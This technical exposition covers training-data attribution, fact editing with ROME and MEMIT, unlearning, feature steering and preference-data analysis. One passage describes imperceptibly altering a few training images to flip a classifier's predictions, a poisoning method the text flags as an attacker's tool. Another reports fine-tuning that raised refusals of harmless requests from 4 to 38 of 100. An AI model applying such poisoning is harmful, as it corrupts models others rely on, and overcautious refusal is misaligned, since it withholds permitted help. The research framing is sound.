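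Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), where L measures how badly the model predicts example zᵢ. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The best weights move to θ̂ + Δ, where the slope must again be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, so is Δ. Expanding around θ̂ and dropping products of small terms gives:

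∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the loss curves around θ̂. The first term is zero because θ̂ was already the minimum. Therefore:

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The model's prediction f for a test case x then changes by about:

(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

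By this formula, an example has a large influence if the model fits it badly and the rest of the data constrains the weights only weakly.

The predictor with 12 examples is simple enough to check the estimate. It outputs the average label, which minimises the squared loss ½(θ − y)² over the training set. For a positive example, the gradient is 7/12 − 1 = −5/12 and H is 1, so removing one has an estimated effect of −5/144. For relabelling, the developer uses the new label's gradient minus the old label's, which gives an estimated effect of −1/12 per example. This estimate is exact here.

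| Positive examples changed | True share after removal | Estimated share after removal | Share after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.479 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.340 | 0 |

The estimate correctly gives three as the smallest number of removals that would flip the prediction. However, it assumes every removal has the same effect, whereas each one has a larger effect than the last because fewer examples remain. After all seven positives are removed, the true share of positives is zero, but the estimate is still 0.34.

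The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that second derivatives exist. Koh and Liang tested the estimates with and without these assumptions. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, which meets them, the estimates closely matched actual retraining. For a small neural network that had not finished training, Koh and Liang had to add a correction to H, and the estimates then had a correlation of 0.86 with retraining. For a loss function with a kink, the estimates were far too large until Koh and Liang replaced the function with a smooth approximation.

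Large language models are a harder case. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, points out that the loss of neural networks is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train them to convergence. H may then have no inverse, or the formula may point away from where retraining would lead. For a model with 32 billion weights, H would also have about 10²¹ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

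### How small the sets are

Yang and colleagues tested two algorithms on five text tasks, using logistic regression so that the algorithms' assumptions hold. The first estimates how removing each training example would change the prediction, then adds up the effects, largest first, until the total is enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. The second starts from the resulting set of examples, recomputes their influences as if they had already been removed, and looks for a smaller set among them. For detecting hate speech from word counts, the second algorithm reduced the average set from 808 to 415 of the 9,632 training examples.

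Success varied greatly between tasks. With word counts as input, the second algorithm found a set for 99% of test tweets, and retraining without it flipped the prediction for 91%. For student essays, where the model predicted whether an essay would get a top grade, it found a set for only 12% and flipped 11%. The second algorithm's smaller sets were also less reliable than the first algorithm's larger ones, which flipped 98% of the predictions on the tweets. Recourse that requires the smallest change is less reliable in the same way.

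*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) looks for training examples to relabel rather than remove. On the hate speech data, flipping a prediction took relabelling 49 examples on average, about 0.5% of the training set, compared with removing 412. The abstract states that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction, but the algorithm found a set for between 61% and 100% of test cases, depending on the task, and retraining confirmed the flip for only 51% to 87% of those sets.

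Relabelling has a much larger advantage here than in the case with 12 examples, and the gradient of logistic regression helps to explain why. An example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, removing the example takes away a pull of 0.1. Relabelling it also adds a pull of 0.9 in the other direction, for a total change of 1, so its estimated effect is ten times that of removal.

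Altering training examples can make the set smaller still. Koh and Liang altered the pixels of training images too slightly for people to notice, then retrained the last layer of an image classifier that told dogs from fish. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Altering ten was enough for all but one of the test images. No developer would repair a model this way, but an attacker with access to the training data might use the method, so a very small set can indicate a security risk.

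### What data attribution can do for larger models

Data attribution estimates how a model would behave if particular training examples had been absent or different. Checking these estimates requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of compute for language models even on a small scale. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples individually from the training data of GPT2-small, a small language model. It took 2,550 training runs, because for each of 50 seeds the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing one example.

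Removing one example at a time is also a poor test. *Under the Influence* notes that the results depend heavily on the randomness of retraining and can miss the effects of groups. If two documents make the same false claim, deleting only one may change nothing, while deleting both would remove the claim.

To test an attribution method, researchers often remove random groups of training examples, retrain the model without each group, and compare the actual changes in its output with those the method predicted. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if the method puts all the groups in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than random. Other tests, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains, check whether a method gives the highest ranks to known supporting examples, such as documents that state a fact. A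 developer can't tell from such a ranking whether deleting those documents would change the model's answer.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, greatly improved the score. They fix the seed, so that the final model depends only on the weight wᵢ given to each training example, with 1 for an example that is present and 0 for one that is removed. Their method then works backwards through every step of the training run and computes exactly how the output f would respond to a small change in each weight. The predicted effect of removing a set S is:

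f(without S) − f(with S) ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

This method doesn't need the Hessian or a model that has reached a minimum of its loss. With a random 1% of the training data removed, it scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The estimate is still a linear approximation, and it gets worse as more data is removed.

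Reaching this accuracy takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each prediction the developer wants to explain. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) introduce SPELL, a method that reduces the computation needed to explain many predictions at once. One backward pass through training can measure how the training examples influence a weighted combination of predictions. SPELL estimates the influences on individual predictions from a limited number of these passes, each paired with a forward pass. They tested it on 500 predictions by a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 examples, and compared the estimates with 300 retrained models.

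| Method | Backward passes through training | Score with 1% of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.39 |

With a fifth of the passes, the score was slightly more than half as high. A developer can now get almost exact estimates for fine-tuning for a handful of important predictions, but thousands of predictions, or pretraining a large model, would still take too much compute.

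MAGIC also answers a narrower question than the developer's. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of any prediction f̂ about a retrained model's output f into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var[f]

Better attribution can reduce only the first part. The second is variation between seeds, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed removes this variation, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to know why an existing model gave a certain answer. A developer who plans to train the next model with a new seed needs the average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging their estimates over several seeds would provide it, but would take several times as much compute.

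The high scores also come from tests that remove random examples, whereas a minimal set contains examples chosen for their extreme estimated effects, and these often resemble each other. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) makes this objection to methods that add up the effects of single examples. The error may be small for random sets but large when a developer removes many closely related examples, and more computation does not reduce it.

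Gunn's own method also uses higher-order terms, which capture how examples act together. Gunn proves that the method can predict the effect of a deletion to within any error ε, if the output is not too sensitive to small changes in the data. The resources needed to train, run and store the model then increase by a factor that grows roughly as 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 means a factor of about 100, and halving the error quadruples the factor. Gunn has checked the assumption about sensitivity only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model.

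### When no small set is responsible

A developer may want to trace an internal part of a model, rather than one answer, to its training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, these components make B more likely. The researchers modified an influence function to measure a training example's effect on the head's strength instead of on a prediction, and to include only the head's own weights.

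The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML code, LaTeX and strings of gibberish. Chen and colleagues retrained four models, with 14 to 160 million weights, over the period in which the heads form. Leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads, while leaving out the same number at random had a negligible effect. But the heads eventually became about as strong in these models as in the others, and in the smallest model they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the examples during the critical period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads are a collective product of the training data. A developer therefore could not prevent them by deleting a small set of examples.

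Adding data worked better. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the influential examples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data made the heads about 10 to 16% stronger by the end of the training period. Patterns from the smallest model helped the largest model more than its own patterns did, which suggests that developers could do some of the search on smaller models. The researchers detected no loss in general language modelling or recall of facts. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, they traced the examples but did not retrain because of the cost.

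### Whether to follow the advice

A minimal set identifies the training examples that a prediction depends on, but those examples may be good data. Yang, Jain and Wallace describe a model that classified a favourable review of a film about sex, drugs and show tunes as negative. Removing one training example would have flipped the prediction. That example was a correctly labelled negative review, which called its film "an overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Deleting it would fix one prediction but leave the model with less evidence about how critics express dislike. The model seems to treat a film's subject as a sign of its quality, so adding more favourable reviews of films on such subjects would be a better remedy.

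These sets can include many correctly labelled examples. In their relabelling experiments, Yang, Xu and Yu flipped 30% of the training labels and computed minimal sets for test cases that the model then got wrong. For hate speech, 87% of the examples in the sets had a wrong label, but for loan applications only 34% did, hardly more than the 30% expected in a random selection. A developer who relabelled the loan sets automatically would introduce about two errors for each one corrected.

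In both studies, the sets are mainly meant to help people contest a decision. A student with a poor grade could argue that the training essays behind it were irrelevant or wrongly marked. The size of the set doesn't show whether the argument is right, and Yang, Jain and Wallace write that a person has to judge the examples. They add that the same prediction may have several different sets, and that the set can depend on the seed, which makes it harder to argue that any particular examples are responsible for the prediction.

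Influence estimates are useful to developers as a guide to which training examples to inspect. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a collection of emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the most influential emails first. This order took fewer checks to repair the data than starting with the emails the model fitted worst or picking emails at random.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. When they removed 20 of the children who had not returned, the model began to make errors on many children in the test data. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 variables had a larger weight than the one for being a child. The influence estimates made it clear, because the four remaining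 children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. All four records were genuine, so none needed to be deleted or relabelled. The right repair was to put the missing children back, which a search limited to removals and new labels can't find.

A developer can also change an influential example without deleting it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, emphasising and rewriting the same examples when fine-tuning language models. It cites recent findings that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of filtering or reweighting data, so a developer still has to retrain the model to test the change.

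One such test shows why side effects need their own constraints. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) examined 200 fine-tuning examples meant to teach a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They estimated how training on each example would change the links between the model's features and its refusals. One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, would strengthen the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. Training on it would also make the model more likely to refuse questions about religious and ethnic groups and less likely to refuse requests about copyright.

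They then removed examples that seemed to mainly affect the wrong features, and retrained the model. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned on all 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Examples removed automatically | 96 | 36 |
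| Examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 |

Human review accounted for most of the gain. However, Habibi and colleagues used one seed and did not compare their selection with removing the same number of examples at random, so part of the gain may have come from the size or balance of the remaining data. None of the three fine-tuned models would have stayed within a limit of ten additional refusals of harmless requests.

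## Finding where a fact is stored and editing it

A developer can also edit a model's weights without retraining it, but must first decide which of the billions of weights to change. An obvious plan is to find where the model stores a fact and change the weights there. Researchers have tested this plan mostly on simple facts, such as which city a building is in, because they can easily check whether an edit worked.

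### Causal tracing

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. Both add their output to the list of numbers that the layer passes on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which of this activity a model needs to recall a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they run the model three times:

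1. Clean run: the model reads the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all of its internal activity.
2. Corrupted run: they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. Restored run: they keep the noise but put back the recorded activity for one token at one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

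The effect of the restored activity is:

P(Seattle | noise, activity restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so restoring activity could raise it by up to 92.2 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the activity at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject and attention in later layers carries this information to the end of the prompt, where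 the model makes its prediction.

### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

To test this conclusion, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value Wk, which holds the subject's properties. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps. ROME computes the subject's key k\* by averaging the MLP's activity over several texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but leaves its general description of the Space Needle unchanged. Finally, it changes the matrix:

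W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), with u = C⁻¹k\*

C summarises the keys that the layer computes for ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the layer now returns the new value. For another subject with key k, the output shifts by (v\* − Wk\*) × uᵀk / uᵀk\*. If the last fraction is 0.1, the other subject's output shifts by a tenth of the Space Needle's change, and if it is zero, the output stays the same. Using C⁻¹ keeps these unwanted shifts as small as possible on average.

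On CounterFact, a test set of false facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original after every edit, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, this figure was 40.4%.

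Meng and colleagues chose to edit the middle layers because of their tracing results. They also tried ROME at other layers and tokens, and edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which matched the tracing results. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts with MEMIT, again using tracing to choose which layers to edit. When they disabled the MLPs in GPT-J while restoring activity, the effect was greatest up to layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8.

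MEMIT first works out what the activity at layer 8 should be for each new fact. It then goes through the six layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the missing change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on, so each contributes about the same amount. The update to each layer is:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R contains the differences between the desired values and the current ones. C₀ represents the existing memories, and a larger C₀ protects them more. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, close to the 27.0% before editing. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, these two figures were only 21.0% and 0.9%.

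### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked individual facts, because tracing often pointed to layers that ROME and MEMIT do not edit. They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieved:

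(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If tracing identifies the best place to edit, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

They then fitted a regression of the form:

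success = αₗ + βₗ × tracing effect + error

Each layer l has its own baseline αₗ and slope βₗ. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This result is partly due to how easily ROME edits succeed. Their average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance is probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But tracing added little even where the layer left more variance unexplained. For success on rephrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing raised that to 30.3%.

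Replacing a fact may not depend much on where the old fact was stored, so Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems. They used ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. For each problem, the table shows the method for which tracing helped most.

| Editing problem | Goal, for a university in Spain | Method | Variance explained by layer | With tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
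| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | Fine-tuning, five layers (tied with one layer) | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave under noise | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

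Fact forcing showed the largest gain, at 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy subject, which both fact forcing and causal tracing use. In the other problems, the choice of answer and whether the edit raised or lowered its probability made little difference. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing a layer from each fact's causal trace.

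The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a tracing method that sets activity to zero. They also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the explanation can't simply be that every layer stores a little of every fact.

### Why the right place can be the wrong lever

Causal tracing and editing intervene on different things:

- Tracing: P(Seattle | noisy subject, do(activity of layer l := clean))
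- Editing: P(Paris | normal subject, do(weights of layer l := new))

Tracing measures how much of the original answer one layer's activity can restore when the model no longer has information about the subject. An edit has to outweigh everything the other layers still contribute. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 points to a model's preference for Seattle over Paris. Restoring the middle layer brings back 4 of the 6 points, so tracing correctly identifies it as the main source. But to make the model answer "Paris", an edit must lower that preference by more than 6 points, which it can do at any of the three layers. Layers in a real model also affect one another, but their outputs are added together in much the same way.

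Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. But they note that rearranging a model's layers badly damages it, so the point at which information enters should matter. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, tracing can't show which of them is best to edit, though it may still have helped researchers choose MLPs over attention, and the last token of the subject over other tokens.

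In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual was correct, but a raise would have got the applicant approved with about half the effort. Similarly, a trace can correctly identify a layer that carries a fact even though editing another layer would work as well or better.

Inferring a location from a successful edit is also unsafe. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention units called heads. They picked the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the 16 heads.

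Wang and Veitch then used preference training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing random heads this way often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and nearly as well as training the whole model. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, though none of these was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The first editing method was weak, which had made the location seem more important than it was.

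### Making a fact hard to recover

Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changes the answer. A developer who wants to remove private or dangerous information also needs to know whether that information can come back. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location matters for this purpose if researchers look for the right mechanism. They agree that editing the locations found by output-based methods such as causal tracing is often no better than updating the whole model.

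A model's recall of an athlete's sport can be divided into two stages. Some MLPs look up the sport and add it to the model's activity for the athlete's name, and later components extract it to form the answer. Methods that locate a fact by measuring effects on the output tend to pick out the later components, because these affect the answer most directly. If a developer edits only the later components, the old sport remains in the model's activity, and a differently worded question may still retrieve it.

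To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activity and selected the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40% more often than the other approaches.

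The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Editing the lookup layers did not always work better. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most choices of location did about equally well. The retraining test was also informative for only one of their tasks, because the old facts were too easy or too hard to recover in the others.

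These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Many layers may work equally well for changing an answer, but fewer work well for making the old answer hard to recover. A developer therefore has to specify the goal before deciding where to edit.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the correct location of facts would help by choosing where to store them. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the details of 1,200 fictional people, split into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers therefore knew where the information was stored and could check whether removal methods changed those weights.

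Hardly any existing methods targeted the weights that held the information. In the smaller model, the most precise of them, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses, where 0.5 is chance. The score is the probability that a weight holding the information ranks above one that doesn't on a measure of how the method changed each weight. SimNPO still removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as a simple method for which Boglioni and colleagues had specified the weights to change.

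Boglioni and colleagues saw the difference when they trained the models further on other people's details and asked for the removed addresses again. The informed method leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone and driving licence numbers. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not store information in such well-defined places, so perhaps no method could find a location as useful as the one the researchers created.

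How easily a developer can remove knowledge also depends on what else uses the same parts of the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and removal methods. Models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

### Which features make good levers

Developers who steer a model with features also have to find the ones that control its behaviour. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used Google's Gemma 2 models to measure both what a feature responds to and what it makes the model write. A feature's input score is high if the feature responds to the words its direction promotes. To get the output score, they strengthened the feature once, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely those words became.

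Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. One responded strongly to the word "primary", but strengthening it had no useful effect and eventually made the model repeat "school". Strengthening another, which had an input score of zero, made the model write coherently about hair. Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in later ones.

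Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, measured against scores published by AxBench, a steering benchmark. Their best filter raised the score from 0.293 with unfiltered features to 0.546 at one layer, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, while prompting scored above 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best for steering it.

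Anthropic's May 2026 note on features' later connections describes two features that responded to "green" and promoted similar words. When the researchers asked the model for the color of grass, suppressing one feature made it answer "Red", while suppressing the other did not change the answer. That second feature fed into features for color codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when they asked for the code for green.

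To test whether these connections predict which features can change a model's answer, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features, and scored the position of the correct one from 0 for first place to 1 for last. A random order would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The connections helped, but a developer would still have to test several features, and the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

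Different methods can also produce the same result. In *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), feature-guided weight edits, an adapted version of ROME and steering could each stop an image classifier from recognising a chosen class, with little effect on other classes. The choice among them then depends on practical matters, such as whether the change should be permanent.

### What repeated edits do to a model

Most of these tests make one edit or a small batch, but a developer who maintains a model would keep correcting it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to GPT-J. Both gradually changed facts they were supposed to leave alone and undid earlier edits, although MEMIT undid just over a third as many edits as ROME. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that even single ROME edits carried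 over poorly to synonyms and to statements with subject and object reversed.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices. General abilities depend heavily on these directions, which repeated edits disrupt. Protecting them preserved much of the models' ability in tests with up to 20,000 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also reduced the damage, by keeping the edited model close to the original.

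The usual tests of an edit can miss severe damage to the model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing. Every edit still counted as successful, and the check on similar facts showed nothing unusual.

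A fourth combination, cautious fine-tuning of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, left its MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. Anand then asked the model about facts that no edit had touched, giving it three conflicting documents with each question, one correct, one outdated and one misleading. Its accuracy had fallen from 59.2% to 47.1%. The test was deliberately hard, but a developer who checked for side effects only with exam scores would have missed this drop and accepted the model.

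Anand also looked for the layer responsible for the damage in a model edited with MEMIT, which had changed five layers. Anand measured how much the model's preference for a document's answer over its own varied from fact to fact. Less variation meant that the model distinguished less between cases. The five changes together reduced the variation by 38%, but no single layer's change altered it by more than 3%. A developer who checked the edits layer by layer would therefore have missed the damage.

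Developers can also build a model with a separate memory for facts. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits such a memory, which stores entries for short sequences of tokens, and avoids large changes to entries that many texts use. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its score on one task fell more than on the others.

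## Reading a preference dataset before training on it

If developers know in advance what a dataset will teach a model, they can change the data or the training instead of repairing the finished model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried this on Dolci, the preference dataset that the non-profit institute Ai2 built for Olmo 3. Dolci has 259,922 pairs of responses, with no record of why one response in each pair is considered better. If the preferred responses are usually more helpful but also contain more emojis, training strengthens both helpfulness and emoji use.

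### Finding what separates preferred from rejected responses

Bhalla and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Ai2's fine-tuning examples. Before any preference training, they trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on this model's activity. They then ran the model over the pairs in Dolci and recorded which features were active in each prompt, preferred response and rejected response. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers sorted features that tend to be active together into 814 groups.

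For each pair of responses and each feature group, they compute:

u = (1/n) Σ (P_g − R_g), summed over the n features g in the group

P_g is 1 if feature g is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response, and 0 otherwise. R_g is the same for the rejected response. Suppose a group has ten features related to refusing. If one passes the threshold only in the preferred response and four pass it only in the rejected one, u is −0.3, which means the rejected response contains more refusal.

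The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by subject, using the features active in either response. This sorting ignores which response people or judge models preferred. If it didn't, the test would be circular, because pairs that reward compliance would end up in the same cluster by construction. For each cluster and feature group, they then calculate:

Δ = (average u inside the cluster) − (average u in all other clusters)

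Subtracting the average elsewhere corrects for differences that appear throughout the dataset. For example, longer responses activate more features, so if preferred responses are usually longer, many groups will have a positive u everywhere. If refusal features average −0.3 among pairs about weapons and 0 elsewhere, Δ is −0.3, so training is predicted to weaken refusals on that subject. The researchers keep only effects with the same sign in both halves of the data. A language model then describes each group and cluster from samples, and a person can read the pairs behind any prediction.

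Another search selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a group of features, and tests how their preferred and rejected responses differ. This distinguishes a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice, although both would show more refusals overall.

Other researchers have also found SAEs useful for studying what language models prefer when they judge responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the best SAE method found over four times as many interpretable features as a method based on principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data.

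### What the reported R² measures

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci's pairs. They had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after this training, and measured how much each feature group's activity in the answers changed. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the actual ones (R² = 0.9). For the search by prompt, R² was 0.58. A group of prompts often covers only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

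An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made before training, but it covers only one model, and the test prompts came from the training data. Both the forecast and the outcome are measured in feature activity, so the score does not show that the method finds 90% of unwanted behaviours or that the descriptions of the feature groups are correct. A rare behaviour adds little to the variance, so the method could miss it and still score well.

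*Predictive Data Debugging*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind the study, argues that this approach is better than asking a language model to read the data. A language model would have to guess what another model will learn, while features show which concepts the trained model uses. The R² does not test this claim, which would require a comparison with a language model's guesses.

### A starting model tilted by a reward

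To work out what to do about a prediction, Bhalla and colleagues use a standard result about training with rewards. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that response. Training looks for a new model π that solves:

maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. Writing out KL as the average of log π − log π₀ turns the objective into:

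−β E_π[log π(y|x) − log(π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL distance between π and the expression inside the last logarithm, scaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The distance is smallest when the two are equal, so the best model is:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

In other words, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Bhalla and colleagues then split the reward into contributions from separate concepts, r = Σ log cᵢ, where cᵢ scores how strongly a response expresses concept i:

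log π\*(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

K(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model includes web links in 20% of its answers to a prompt, so the odds of a link are 0.25. Answers with links get 2β more reward, 0.5β for being more helpful and 1.5β for the links themselves. Training multiplies the odds by e², to about 1.85, so 65% of answers have links. If the developer could remove the 1.5β, the model would still learn to be more helpful, but the odds would rise only to 0.41 and the share to 29%.

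This split assumes that the concepts are independent. If helpful answers in the data almost always contain links, no calculation can cleanly separate the contribution of helpfulness from that of links, and removing one also removes part of the other.

### Four remedies from one formula

Dolci's developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model. With a correction for an unwanted concept, the loss for one pair is:

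−log σ(βd + λa)

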